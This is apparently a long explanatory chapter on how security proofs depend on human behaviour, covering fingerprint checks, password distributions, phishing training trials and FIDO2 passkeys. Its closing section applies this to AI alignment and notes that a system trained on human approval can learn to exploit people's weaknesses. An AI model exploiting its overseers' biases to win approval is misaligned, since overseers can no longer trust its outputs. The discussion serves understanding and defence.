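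People who want to check may not know how. *Performance and Usability of Visual and Verbal Fingerprints* (Livsey, Petrie and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of Signal by Schröder and colleagues in which 21 of 28 computer science students failed to verify the other person's key. In studies of WhatsApp, Viber and Telegram, participants did not know they should verify keys and could not do it without further instruction.

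A security check doesn't protect a user who skips it, but a few careful users can expose an attack on many. Suppose that 3% of users compare fingerprints, the share who performed a check in the voting study cited by Kiayias and colleagues, and that they miss 43.5% of near-matches. If an attacker intercepts 1,000 conversations, about 17 people should notice. If those people report what they see and somebody believes them, this would deter someone who wants to spy on everybody in secret, though not someone who is after one particular person.

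### Warnings and habituation

Responding to a warning takes less work for Alice than making a comparison, because the software has already found the problem. She only has to notice the warning, understand it and act on it. Cranor describes an experiment that she, Egelman and Hong published in 2008, in which participants believed they were in a study of online shopping. They bought paper clips from Amazon. When they checked their email for the receipt, they found a fake request to approve a delay by following a link to amazonaccounts.net.

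Most participants fell for the message, although the results differed significantly between the groups. One participant said that amazonaccounts.net was a genuine address. Others repeatedly closed the browser, went back to the email and clicked the link again. They had evidently noticed that something was wrong, but not that the email was the cause.

Security is also a secondary task, as Cranor puts it. These participants wanted their paper clips, and the warning interrupted the order. People who see many warnings that turn out not to matter learn to dismiss them without reading them, which researchers call habituation.

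Mismatches can have the same effect, because most of them will be false alarms. People in Turner and colleagues' 60-digit group rejected 2% of identical pairs. If one comparison in 10,000 were an attack with a near-match, then at the measured rates only about one reported mismatch in 350 would come from an attack. A user who sees a mismatch and assumes that she misread the code will nearly always be right, but she will also dismiss the mismatch when Eve is attacking.

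Habituation can be avoided. Cranor also summarises a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, in which 2,227 people saw software installation dialogs while doing something else. The researchers tried several ways to draw attention to the information that distinguished suspicious software from harmless software. The new dialogs reduced suspicious installations without preventing harmless ones. Making people swipe, type or wait worked particularly well, and in a follow-up study, swiping and typing still worked after many exposures. The participants did not know that the researchers were studying warnings, so the results are better evidence about ordinary behaviour than results from a task that consists only of comparing codes.

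### What reduces the miss rate

Changing the code's format is the easiest improvement with a measured benefit. Replacing hexadecimal with sentences cut misses from 10.4% to 3.0%, and replacing it with plain digits cut them to 6.3%. Sentences led people to reject more genuine codes, mostly when a line break split a long sentence, and they suit only people who read the language well. Grouping the characters differently had no significant effect on detection.

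Clearer wording probably helps too. In their pilot study, Turner and colleagues asked 60 people "Are Alice and Bob's messages safe?", and 17 of them (28%) accepted at least one random mismatch. For the main study, they changed the question to "Do the numbers match?" and added a screen of instructions, and the share fell to 12%. The pilot participants were friends and family, while those in the main study were paid workers, so the wording may explain only part of the difference. Turner and colleagues also cite follow-up studies in which new wording and a redesigned interface helped Signal users understand the check and complete it correctly.

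In a design called compare-and-select, the phone shows several fingerprints and the user picks the one that matches Bob's card or reports that none does. Tan and colleagues found that people made more mistakes this way, even though the design should force them to look because they can't just press "same". A likely reason is that a near-match stands out as the best answer when the alternatives look nothing like the card.

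A more promising approach is for Alice to read the string on the printer's display and type it into her laptop, which does the comparison. Vaudenay gives this as an example of a channel his protocol could use. A typing error makes the laptop reject a genuine printer, but an inattentive Alice can no longer approve a mismatch by pressing a button. Typing helps only if she enters the information that Eve would have to change. The verification code in the redesigned MP-Auth protocol doesn't include any payment details, so entering part of the recipient's account number from her own note would be a more direct check.

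Alice also has to copy the code from the printer. After successfully substituting her key, Eve knows which code will pass the laptop's check. If she poses as the airport's technical support and sends Alice that code, and Alice types it in without looking at the printer, the laptop will accept Eve's key.

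## Passwords as samples from a distribution

The challenge-response login described earlier is open to offline guessing if Alice uses her password as the key. Password-authenticated key exchange prevents this. It lets two parties who share only a password agree on a strong session key, and Eve can test a guess only by taking part in a login. The best-known theorem limits her chance of success to the number of guesses she makes divided by the number of possible passwords. It assumes that every password is equally likely, which data on real passwords have shown to be badly wrong.

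### One guess per login

Bellovin and Merritt proposed the first such protocol in 1992. Bellare, Pointcheval and Rogaway proved the security of its core in *Authenticated Key Exchange Secure against Dictionary Attacks* (2000). The protocol uses a group with a generator $g$. Anyone can compute $g^x$ from $x$. The hardness assumption is that no feasible program can compute $g^{xy}$ from $g^x$ and $g^y$.

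1. Alice picks a random $x$, encrypts $g^x$ with her password and sends the result with her name.
2. The server picks a random $y$ and replies with $g^y$, encrypted with the same password.
3. Each side decrypts the other's message and computes $g^{xy}$. A hash of this value, the two names, $g^x$ and $g^y$ is the session key.

Eve can decrypt a recorded message with every password on her list, but each attempt produces a plausible group element, so she can't tell which password is right. To test a guess, she has to take part in the protocol. If she poses as the server and encrypts her own value with a guessed password, she gets Alice's session key only if the guess is correct, and a wrong guess rules out one password.

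The theorem covers passwords drawn uniformly and independently from a set of size $N$, and treats the encryption as ideal, meaning perfectly random for each password. Eve's task is to tell a real session key from a random string. Her advantage is twice her probability of success minus one, so blind guessing gives zero. If she sends $q$ messages of her own, then

$$\text{advantage} \le \frac{q}{N} + \varepsilon,$$

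where $\varepsilon$ is negligible if the group is large enough. Logins that she merely overhears do not count towards $q$, and extra computing time affects only $\varepsilon$. With a million possible passwords and ten messages, the first term is one in 100,000.

Something outside the proof has to keep $q$ small. A server can detect failed logins and respond by blocking an address, locking the account or requiring a CAPTCHA, although locking accounts also lets Eve shut Alice out. But $q$ includes guesses Eve makes by posing as the server, and the real server never receives those. *Reverse Online Guessing Attacks on PAKE Protocols* (2026) highlights this threat, which arises when the client has only the password to authenticate the server.

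### Two distributions with the same entropy

Bellare and colleagues knew that users might choose poor passwords, and they described uniformly distributed passwords as a simple case. Other researchers kept assuming a uniform distribution for years. According to *On the Implications of Zipf's Law in Passwords* (2016), one reason was that the assumption makes numerical security results easy to derive.

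Real users prefer some passwords to others. Let $p_1$ be the probability of the most common password, $p_2$ that of the next, and so on. Eve's best strategy is to try them in that order. In 2012 Bonneau, in *The science of guessing*, compared several ways to measure how well a distribution resists her:

- Shannon entropy, $H_1 = -\sum p_i \log_2 p_i$, is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed on average to identify a password. It assumes that Eve may ask whether the password belongs to any set she likes. A login page lets her ask about only one password at a time.
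- Min-entropy, $H_\infty = -\log_2 p_1$, depends only on the most common password.
- The success rate $\lambda_q = p_1 + \dots + p_q$ is the share of accounts that Eve breaks with $q$ guesses at each.
- The work factor $\mu_\alpha$ is the number of guesses per account she needs to break a share $\alpha$ of accounts.

An invented example with two password distributions shows how far these measures can diverge. In the first, users choose equally among 1,024 passwords. In the second, half the users choose equally among ten favourites, and the other half choose equally among 26,214 other passwords.

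| Measure | Even | Skewed |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Min-entropy | 10 bits | 4.3 bits |
| Average guesses to find a password | 513 | 6,562 |
| Accounts broken after ten guesses | 1% | 50% |
| Guesses per account to break half | 512 | 10 |
| Guesses per account to break three quarters | 768 | 13,117 |

Entropy doesn't distinguish the two, and the average number of guesses makes the skewed distribution look nearly 13 times stronger. Yet an attacker who makes at most ten guesses per account gets into half of the accounts. The average can be even more misleading with real data. In a set of 32 million passwords leaked from the gaming website RockYou in 2009, more than twenty users seem to have had random 128-bit strings as passwords. Those users alone push the average above $2^{106}$ guesses.

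### Seventy million Yahoo users

Bonneau measured the distribution of passwords among 69,301,337 Yahoo users with the company's cooperation. For 48 hours in May 2011, a program in front of some of Yahoo's login servers combined each password with a secret random value, hashed the result and counted how often each hash appeared. He received the counts only after the secret value had been destroyed, so he could see how common each password was but not what it was.

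In Bonneau's data, the most common password belonged to 1.08% of accounts. Bonneau converts an attacker's success rate into bits by calculating how long a random key would have to be to give the same protection. Against an attacker who makes ten guesses per account, the passwords provided 9.1 bits. His rule of thumb is that such an attacker compromises around 1% of accounts, but 9.1 bits corresponds to 1.8%.

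He also compared groups of users. Users of Yahoo's shopping service, who had stored a payment card, chose the most popular passwords less often, and ten guesses would break about 0.7% of their accounts. But their passwords were no stronger than average against an attacker who can make unlimited guesses. Across all the groups he studied, ten guesses would break between about 0.5% and 5.5% of accounts. An attacker with a list of 1,000 common passwords in the wrong language did at most 4.8 times worse than one with the right list.

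Bonneau takes this as evidence against the view that people choose weak passwords only because they don't care about the account. If indifference were the only cause, storing a payment card should have made more difference to password strength. He suggests that users may be unable to control how hard their passwords are to guess. The data fit that explanation but don't rule out indifference, since someone may store a card and still expect the bank to cover any loss.

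### Replacing the uniform bound

The proof by Bellare and colleagues shows that each message Eve sends rules out at most one password and that she learns nothing about the others. When passwords are not equally likely, the same reasoning suggests replacing $q/N$ with $\lambda_q$, the combined probability of the $q$ most popular passwords, because Eve eliminates those first.

Some researchers used min-entropy instead, which gives the bound $q \cdot p_1$. The bound holds because no password is more common than the first, but it quickly becomes useless as $q$ grows, reaching 100% after 93 guesses with Yahoo's figures.

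A third option is to model the whole distribution with a formula. Under Zipf's law, the password of rank $r$ has probability proportional to $1/r^s$ for some constant $s$. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2014), in *Zipf's Law in Passwords*, fitted such curves to 56 million passwords and concluded that the law holds "perfectly". If $s$ is below 1, the success rate after $q$ guesses grows roughly in proportion to $q^{1-s}$.

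The next table compares three bounds with success rates derived from Bonneau's results. The uniform bound uses $N$ = 29.5 million, the number of users (42.5%) whose password was unique in the sample, so there were at least that many different passwords. The power curve, $1\% \times q^{0.28}$, is a rough fit made for this comparison and does not come from either paper.

| Guesses per account | Accounts broken | Uniform bound | Min-entropy bound | Power curve |
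|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08% | 0.000003% | 1.08% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 0.00003% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 7.9% (English-language users) | 0.003% | none | 6.9% |
| 55,000 | 25% | 0.19% | none | 21% |
| 2.1 million | 50% (partly extrapolated) | 7% | none | 59% |

After ten guesses, the uniform assumption understates the danger by a factor of more than 50,000. The factor shrinks as Eve makes more guesses but is still above 2,000 after a thousand guesses. The simple power curve stays within 20% of the measured values throughout.

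The curve also shows how little a stricter limit on guesses achieves. Cutting the limit from 100 guesses to ten only about halves Eve's success rate, from 3.6% to 1.9%, because her first few guesses account for most of her successes. Under the uniform bound, the same cut reduces her success rate tenfold. Banning the most popular passwords should help much more. If the top 1,000 disappeared and everyone else's choices stayed the same, ten guesses would break only about 0.02% of the remaining accounts. But the users who had to choose again would probably settle on new favourites, so the real improvement would be smaller.

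"Perfectly" overstates the fit. Bonneau had already found that the estimated exponent of a power law fell as the sample grew, from 4.21 with 100,000 users to 2.99 with all 69 million. (He used a different form of the law, so these numbers are not comparable with $s$.) He chose a more flexible formula, but a statistical test rejected that too. In December 2015 Bonneau released the *Yahoo Password Frequency Corpus*, a version of his counts altered slightly to protect privacy. Zipf's law fits these counts closely, except possibly among the rarest passwords. That exception matters when Eve has a stolen password file, but hardly matters for online guessing, because there she never gets that far down the list.

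### Counting characters

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to estimate password strength without any such data. Its guideline gave a password 4 bits of entropy for the first character, 2 bits for each of the next seven, 1.5 bits for each character from the ninth to the twentieth, and 1 bit for each one after that. Requiring capitals and non-alphabetic characters added 6 bits, and checking passwords against an extensive dictionary added up to 6 more. The lower of two security levels limited an attacker's chance of success to at most one in 1,024. Requiring seven characters gave 16 bits, so a website could allow $2^{16}/2^{10} = 64$ guesses.

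In *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies* (2010), Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues tested these numbers on the RockYou passwords. They ranked the passwords in a training sample of five million by popularity and used the list to attack a separate million. The table shows how many passwords they guessed within the limit that NIST considered safe.

| Minimum length | NIST entropy | Guesses allowed | Guessed | NIST's limit |
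|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 16 bits | 64 | 3.21% | 0.097% |
| 8 | 18 bits | 256 | 6.04% | 0.097% |
| 9 | 19.5 bits | 724 | 7.19% | 0.097% |
| 10 | 21 bits | 2,048 | 7.12% | 0.097% |

The attack succeeded between 33 and 74 times as often as the guideline allowed. Longer passwords were harder to guess, but the extra guesses allowed by the formula more than made up for this. Changing the number of bits per character would not have fixed the formula, because it implies that success grows in proportion to the number of guesses. For seven-character passwords, it predicts that 65,536 guesses break every account. This underestimates the attacker's success at the start and overestimates it later. In the experiment, four guesses broke almost 1% of accounts and 50,000 broke just over 25%.

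Required digits and capitals added less strength than the formula assumed because people put them in predictable places. Of passwords with at least seven characters that mixed digits with other characters, 77% had the digits at the end. Adding a "1" to the end of each guess cracked 11% of such passwords. Of the seven-letter strings taken from passwords with a capital, about 89% were all capitals or had only the first letter capitalised.

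Banning common passwords worked better, but the remaining passwords were still easier to guess than the formula implied. With a list of 50,000 banned passwords, the old guideline allowed 4,096 guesses. Within that number, an attacker who knew the list guessed 0.85% of the passwords, nearly nine times the permitted share.

### Models that predict what users choose

Bonneau's method measures a whole population and is of little use for judging a password that only one person uses. To rate such a password, researchers build models that estimate how likely a user is to choose it. They train these models on known passwords, and attackers can use the same models to decide what to guess next.

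A probabilistic grammar divides a password into parts. Suppose that 4% of passwords consist of eight letters followed by three digits, that 1% of the eight-letter parts are "password", and that 10% of the three-digit parts are "123". The grammar gives "password123" a probability of $0.04 \times 0.01 \times 0.1$, or one in 25,000, even if the string never appeared in the training data. A Markov model multiplies the probabilities of each character given the few before it. Neural networks, including language models, replace the Markov model's table of probabilities with a learned function that can use more of the preceding string. Websites can use such a network to set a minimum strength for new passwords and retrain it when users' habits change.

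All these models predict how users choose passwords, so a password that a model fails to guess may still be weak. Bonneau notes that Dell'Amico and colleagues attacked a set of passwords that Schneier had studied three years earlier and were about a hundred times more efficient, simply because they had a better word list. Whether a password would survive a billion guesses therefore depends on how the attacker chooses them.

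The best model also depends on the attack. In 2023 Wang, Shan and colleagues argued that measuring the accuracy of password strength meters, which rate a password as the user types it, requires different metrics for online and offline guessing. They also cite research in which accurate meters led people to choose stronger passwords. At Yahoo, by contrast, users who had signed up with a meter and a six-character minimum were no safer against ten guesses than those who had signed up with neither, and their passwords were only about one bit stronger against offline guessing. Yahoo's meter may have been inaccurate, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

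### Leaked data, reused passwords and changing habits

Most of this evidence comes from stolen passwords, and people may choose better ones for their bank or employer than for a gaming site. Weir and colleagues acknowledge that none of their data came from corporate logins. Bonneau's study provides a check because its Yahoo passwords did not come from a leak. Ten guesses would break 1.8% of accounts at Yahoo, 2.1% at RockYou and 1.1% at another gaming site, Battlefield Heroes. The leaks were therefore a fair guide to online guessing at a large email provider, though all three data sets are now more than a decade old.

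A distribution describes what Eve knows about a stranger's password. But people reuse passwords, so if she has Alice's password from another site, her first guess may have a far better than 1.08% chance of being right, and a limit on guesses does not help if it is. Weir and colleagues cite a study of computers infected by the Torpig botnet, in which 28% of users had the same password on several sites. In the theorem by Bellare and colleagues, each client has one password for all servers, so reuse alone does not invalidate it. But once Eve has obtained the password, the theorem no longer guarantees the security of later logins in which she interferes.

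Users also adapt their passwords to the policy, so data collected under one policy may not predict what happens under another. RockYou had no uniform policy, and Weir and colleagues simulated longer minimum lengths by leaving out the shorter passwords. But someone who picks ten characters unprompted may be more careful than someone who adds "123" because a website rejected her first choice. Yahoo users who had changed their passwords five or more times had unusually strong ones, but they had made those changes voluntarily. Bonneau notes that people forced to change their passwords often choose predictable variations of the old ones.

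### What NIST requires now

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) reverse much of the older advice. For passwords that a server checks, they require the following:

- At least 15 characters if the password is the only factor, or eight if the login also needs something else, such as a device.
- A check of the whole password against a blocklist of common, expected or compromised passwords. If a password is on the list, the user must choose another.
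- No other composition rules, such as a mandatory digit or symbol.
- No periodic changes, though the website must force a change if there is evidence of a compromise.
- A limit on failed attempts.
- Support for password managers, which can generate random passwords and so remove the user's habits from the distribution.

The blocklist and the ban on composition rules match the findings on popular passwords and predictable digits. NIST gives "Password1!" as an example of what attackers are likely to try. It says a very large blocklist adds little, because the list only has to cover the passwords an attacker could try before reaching the limit on attempts. Websites must also help users choose a strong replacement, to discourage trivial changes to a banned password.

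The 15-character minimum has less support in these studies. Weir and colleagues had no data from any site that required more than six characters, and they guessed 7% of the passwords with ten or more characters. A long password can be a common phrase, so how well the new minimum works will depend on what people type to fill the extra space.

The guideline also addresses stolen password files, where a limit on guesses doesn't help. Servers must store passwords as salted hashes, which are slow to compute and differ even between users with the same password. Bonneau concluded that no practical amount of slow hashing would stop an attacker from breaking many accounts. NIST therefore recommends, but does not require, an additional step that uses a secret key stored separately from the password file. As long as that key stays secret, Eve can't test guesses offline, however predictable the passwords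 are. Predictability still matters at the login page. Even an unguessable password, whether a manager generates it or Alice computes it from a memorised key, doesn't protect her if she types it into a phishing site, a weakness that passkeys avoid.

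## Limited effort, and designs that stop relying on the user

Websites and employers teach people to recognise phishing sites, but many people don't follow the advice. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but few of them predict how many people will comply.

### Why people ignore security rules

*A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) divides the path from a warning or rule to the right action into stages. Alice has to notice the message, pay attention long enough to take it in, understand it, and know what to do. If the message was part of a training course, she has to remember it and recognise a situation where it applies. She also needs the motivation and ability to act.

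The framework helps a designer find the stage at which people fail. For example, Cranor cites an eye-tracking study in which most users never looked for the browser's padlock icon, so a clearer icon would not have helped them. But she describes the framework as a kind of checklist and deliberately leaves the relationships between its parts vague. The framework classifies failures but does not predict how often they happen.

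*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) argues that organisations should manage employees' willingness to follow security rules like a financial budget. According to Sasse, in *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, the idea came from interviews with employees and security managers. Employees respond more to perceived effort than to measurable effort, and perceived effort adds up across tasks. It includes mental work, delays, and restarting after a failure. Sasse's examples include spending 30 minutes a day logging in and two hours a month updating passwords. People whose tolerance runs out find ways around the rules, such as using gadgets that jiggle the mouse to stop the screen from locking.

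The compliance budget is a problem for security proofs that include a person, because each proof separately assumes that the user will do some task, such as comparing payment details or checking a key fingerprint. A user might do any one of these tasks but not all of them in the same week. An experiment that gives participants a single security task may therefore overestimate how many people would comply in ordinary life.

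The theory predicts that each extra demand will make people less willing to meet the next one, but it doesn't supply a unit of effort or the size of anyone's effort budget. Sasse mentions laboratory work that used a workload questionnaire to measure perceived effort. In *Modelling the human and technological costs and benefits of USB memory stick security*, part of a related project, Beautement, Coles and colleagues discuss how a model like those central banks use for interest rates could help organisations weigh up investments in security.

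### The price of a minute a day

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, gives a rule that does produce numbers. Suppose an attack harms a share $p$ of users each year and costs each victim an amount $H$. Advice that lowers this share by $\Delta p$ is worth following only if its cost per user satisfies

$$\Delta\text{Cost} < \Delta p \cdot H.$$

Herley applies this to the advice to inspect web addresses. He estimates that 0.37% of users fall for phishing each year and assumes that each victim spends ten hours repairing the damage. The average user therefore loses $0.0037 \times 600 = 2.22$ minutes a year to phishing. Inspecting addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long. For 180 million American adults online, with time valued at $14.50 an hour, phishing costs victims $96 million a year in lost time, while following the advice would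 cost users $15.9 billion.

To break even, the advice could take no more than 0.36 seconds a day if it prevented every case of phishing. In Herley's example it prevents only half, which lowers the limit to 0.18 seconds. Spending a minute a day would be worthwhile only if each case took up at least 1,640 hours, even if the advice prevented every case.

Few private individuals lose that much time, but a hospital might if one employee's click lets in ransomware. The rule's result therefore depends on whose losses are counted. An employer may benefit from employees' caution while the employees make most of the effort, which would explain why employers keep issuing security rules that employees ignore.

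Herley's upper limit on the benefit also has a weakness, because he observed the 0.37% rate among people who already took some care. If everyone stopped checking, attackers would presumably catch more of them. The calculation is convincing when applied to additional advice, but it can't show that the care people already take is wasted.

The rule gives a break-even point but not a compliance rate. Herley interprets people's behaviour as a judgment that the advice takes too much effort, but they would behave the same way if they had never noticed the advice or had forgotten it, as Cranor's framework allows. A proof needs the share of people who will follow a particular rule when someone is trying to make them break it, and none of the three models provides that number.

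### What phishing training achieves

Many organisations hope that training will make the human assumption true. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American healthcare provider. The organisation randomly assigned the employees to five groups of about 3,950 and, in 2023, sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, either static or interactive, with either general advice or advice about that email. In the control group, the link led to an error page.

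Training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 13.7%). The average failure rate fell by 1.7 percentage points, from roughly 14% to roughly 12%. This makes little difference to an attacker who needs only one victim. If he sends such an email to ten employees who decide independently, the probability that at least one clicks is about 77% without training and 72% with it.

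The content of the email affected click rates far more than the training did. A message about their Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about holiday policy drew clicks from 30.8%. A real attacker can choose a message that works. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once, including hundreds who had not clicked on any of the first seven emails.

One reason for the small effect is that only employees who clicked received a training page, so many in the training groups never saw one. The trial recorded 9,049 first-time training sessions, equal to about 57% of the number of people assigned to training. More than half of all sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. The trial therefore measured the effect of an organisation running a training programme, which is smaller than the effect attentive study might have. People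 completed repeat sessions as often as first ones, so fatigue doesn't explain the lack of interest.

Employees who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who started one and left. Those who completed it may already have been more careful. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because employees who completed static training showed no such benefit. However, employees had to answer every question to finish the interactive version, so completing it may have selected more strongly for conscientious people.

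Ho and colleagues also looked at the annual security course that all employees had to take. How recently someone had taken it made no significant difference to whether they clicked. This could also mean that the course had a lasting benefit, since there was no untrained group for comparison. The researchers consider a lasting benefit unlikely because the gains from training disappeared within months in earlier studies.

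The trial has other limits. It covered one organisation and counted clicks, although some people who click would stop before entering a password. The error page may have taught the control group something. The trial also didn't measure whether training led people to report suspicious emails faster, which matters because fast reports from a few employees could protect everyone else against a mass mailing.

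Other evidence is more favourable to training. Ho and colleagues summarise laboratory studies in which people got better at spotting phishing and retained what they learned for at least several days. Siadati and colleagues analysed another company, with 19,000 employees, and concluded that training helped people recognise persuasive phishing emails. A study of 7,089 Korean organisations found fewer security incidents where staff spent more time on training. But neither workplace study was randomised, and organisations that spend more on training may also buy better defences. Some studies without a control group report that failure rates fell over time, but sending an easier email later would produce the same fall.

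Randomised workplace trials have been less encouraging. Caputo and colleagues found that training had no significant effect. In a 15-month study of 14,000 employees by Lain and colleagues, people who received training did worse than the control group. A smaller trial by the same team found a slight improvement, but emails that only warned of consequences worked just as well. The laboratory and workplace results are compatible if people can learn to recognise phishing but rarely think about it while working.

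A reduction of 1.7 points may still be worthwhile. By Herley's rule, training that takes most employees a few seconds needs to prevent very little harm to justify their time, although the organisation also has to pay for the programme and run it. But no trial supports assuming in a proof that trained employees won't click.

### A login that checks the address itself

Ho and colleagues suggest that an organisation with limited money may get more from technical measures, such as hardware keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site. With these measures, software checks that the site is genuine, which people do badly.

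Herley's examples show why reading web addresses is hard for people. Users first learned to distrust addresses made up only of numbers. Attackers then registered misspelt names, such as paypa1.com with a digit in place of the last letter, and later put the real name in the wrong part of a longer address. Some genuine addresses also look wrong, such as 365online.com, where Bank of Ireland ran its online banking. Alice therefore needs both the rules for reading an address and a list of exceptions.

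A passkey avoids the question of whether an address looks right. It is a private signing key that Alice's phone, computer or security key (a small hardware device) keeps for one website. When she enrols, her device creates a pair of keys. The website stores the public key, which can check signatures but can't create them, and the device files the private key under the site's domain, say bank.example. FIDO2, the standard behind passkeys, then handles a login as follows:

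1. The bank sends a fresh random challenge to the page that Alice has open.
2. The page asks the browser for a signature and names the domain whose key it wants. The browser compares that domain with the real address of the page and refuses if the page doesn't belong to it.
3. The browser writes down the challenge and the page's address, and passes a hash of this record to the device along with the domain.
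4. The device looks for a key filed under that domain. If it has one, it asks Alice to approve the login by pressing a button, entering a PIN or using her fingerprint.
5. The device signs, and the browser sends the signature and its record to the bank. The bank checks the signature with the public key, and also checks that the record contains its own address and the challenge it just sent.

Leaving out some details, the signature is

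$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{sk}\big(h(\text{domain}),\ \text{approval},\ h(\text{challenge},\ \text{address})\big),$$

where $sk$ is the private key, $h$ is a hash function and "approval" records how Alice confirmed the login.

Suppose Eve lures Alice to bank-login.example, starts her own login at the real bank and forwards the bank's challenge. If Eve's page asks for the bank.example key, the browser refuses at step 2. If it asks for a key for its own domain, the device has none. Even if Alice had once created a passkey on Eve's site, it would be a different key, and the bank would reject its signature. So even if Alice fully believes the page, she has nothing useful to give Eve. A code from a text message, by contrast, works for whoever types it in. A password manager gives partial protection, because it won't fill in the password on the wrong site, but Alice can usually copy the password and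 paste it there herself.

Any login that withstands an attacker who relays messages needs an assumption about the channel. Passkeys assume that the browser reports the page's address correctly and that the bank's address leads to the bank. Security then depends on the software and the internet's certificate system, where previously it depended on Alice noticing a wrong address.

### What the FIDO2 proofs cover

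The security argument resembles the earlier reduction. Suppose the bank accepts Eve's login although Alice's device never signed that challenge for a page at the bank's address. Then either the challenge repeated an old one, two different records had the same hash, or Eve produced a signature without the private key. The first is very unlikely if challenges are long and random, and the other two would break the hash function or the signature scheme. The argument doesn't require Alice to recognise a fake page.

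Barbosa, Boldyreva and colleagues (2020) published the first such analysis of the actual standard in *Provable Security Analysis of FIDO2*. They proved the authentication security of WebAuthn, the part that lets a website request and check signatures. The other main part, CTAP2, governs communication between the computer and a separate device such as a security key. They could prove CTAP2 secure only "in a weak sense".

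Barbosa and colleagues later corrected their proofs and changed their model of how WebAuthn and CTAP work together. *FIDO2, CTAP 2.1, and WebAuthn 2* (Bindel, Cremers and Zhao, 2022) analysed newer versions of both. *Privacy and Security of FIDO2 Revisited* (2025), written by a group that included three of the original researchers, reviewed the earlier work and concluded that every previous analysis had at least one limitation, such as impractical assumptions about a trusted setup or an inadequate security model. These problems show that any claim that FIDO2 is "proven secure" depends on the version and the model. They are not a reason to go back to passwords, because the protection against fake websites comes from a simple mechanism.

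Some assumptions about the user remain. Alice has to keep control of her device. SandboxAQ's *Is FIDO2 Ready for the Quantum Era?* explains that websites and manufacturers can choose whether pressing a button is enough or the user must enter a PIN. If a button is enough, anyone who steals the device can use it. If a PIN is required, the thief needs that as well, so Alice must keep it secret. She also has to avoid installing malicious software, because a program that controls her browser could falsify the website's address or take over her session after she logs in.

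### Where people come back in

A website that accepts passkeys usually accepts other ways in as well. Let $P_i$ be Eve's chance of breaking into the account by method $i$. Because she can choose the method, her overall chance is at least as high as the largest of them:

$$P \ge \max_i P_i.$$

Suppose that 5% of users would read a text-message code to a caller. If the bank accepts such codes in place of a passkey, Eve can get into at least 5% of the accounts she targets, however secure the passkey is. Her fake page only has to state that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for a password and a code. Alice again has to notice the deception herself. Adding a passkey therefore makes logging in easier but does not necessarily make the account harder to steal. To make it harder to steal, the bank has to switch off the weaker methods or at least restrict what they can be used for.

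Recovery is harder to switch off, because people lose their phones. If Alice can regain access through a link sent to her email, anyone who controls her email can too. If she has to call a help desk, its staff must distinguish her from an impostor who knows her date of birth and has a plausible story. The human assumption is then about the employee, who may be judged on how quickly he helps callers. Stricter checks also cost money. Herley estimated that each password reset involving staff cost $10, so a bank with 48 million customers would spend $48 million if a tenth of them needed one. A second passkey on a separate device would avoid many such calls if Alice sets it up before she loses the first and doesn't keep the two devices together.

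Enrolment needs care for a similar reason. The bank trusts whichever public key it receives when someone adds a passkey to Alice's account. If Eve gets in once with a stolen password, she may be able to add her own passkey and then log in with a valid signature even after Alice changes the password. The FIDO2 proofs can guarantee that the holder of the enrolled key is logging in, but whether that person is Alice depends on how the bank checked the user's identity at enrolment.

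Eve can also persuade Alice to do something harmful after logging in, such as paying a false invoice or letting a malicious app read her email. Alice is on the real website and has used her real passkey, so every check succeeds. Phoolproof, which signs payments on the phone, has the same weakness.

### The limit of automation

Taking a decision away from the user works only if a machine can check the property that matters. Passkeys meet this condition because the browser has the address of the page and the device stores the domain where Alice enrolled. Comparing the two requires no judgement, and the check doesn't become less reliable over repeated logins.

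Cranor advises designers to keep people out of the loop whenever possible, and gives antivirus software as an example. Early programs asked the user what to do about each virus, while later ones quarantined infected files automatically. But she points out that some decisions depend on context that is hard to give to a computer. An attached invoice may be suspicious only because Alice never ordered anything from that supplier.

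Sometimes a designer can automate part of such a decision. A bank can check whether the name on an account matches the name Alice typed, or delay the first payment to a new recipient by a day. But it can't check whether the email giving her the account number really came from her builder. Alice would have to rely on her memory or phone the builder to find out, so the safety of the payment still depends on whether she is willing to call.

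## Human models in proposed alignment guarantees

AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, also depends on judgments that software can't make directly, such as whether a system's goals match people's values or whether its answer to an open research question is right. Proposed guarantees therefore give a person a role in the argument. Her choices may be evidence of what people want, her verdict may decide which answer is correct, or her beliefs may determine whether the system has deceived anyone.

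Each role depends on an assumption about people, just as a security proof depends on H, its model of the user. Eve threatens this assumption by deliberately looking for the user's weaknesses, whereas an AI system trained on people's approval can learn to exploit them without aiming to, because training reinforces whatever wins approval.

### Learning values from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring someone's reward function, a numerical description of what she wants, from what she does. It needs an assumption about how wants lead to actions. A common choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which a person picks option $a$ with probability

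$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta U(b)}}.$$

Here $U(a)$ is the option's value to her, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks better options. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and with a very large $\beta$ she almost always picks the best option. Between these extremes she sometimes makes mistakes, but large ones less often than small ones.

An invented example shows what happens when mistakes follow a different pattern. Suppose option A is worth 1 more to Alice than option B, and $\beta = 1$. Under the model, she picks A 73% of the time. But B comes first on the menu, so she chooses as if B were worth 1.5 more than it is. She now picks A only 38% of the time, since $1/(1+e^{0.5}) \approx 0.38$. A learner that doesn't account for the bias infers from the formula that B is better by 0.5. Its 95% confidence interval for B's advantage runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 after 100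 choices and from 0.46 to 0.54 after 10,000, so more data narrows the interval around the wrong value.

Other errors in the model do less harm. If the learner assumes $\beta = 1$ when the true value is 2, it infers differences twice as large as the real ones but still ranks the options correctly.

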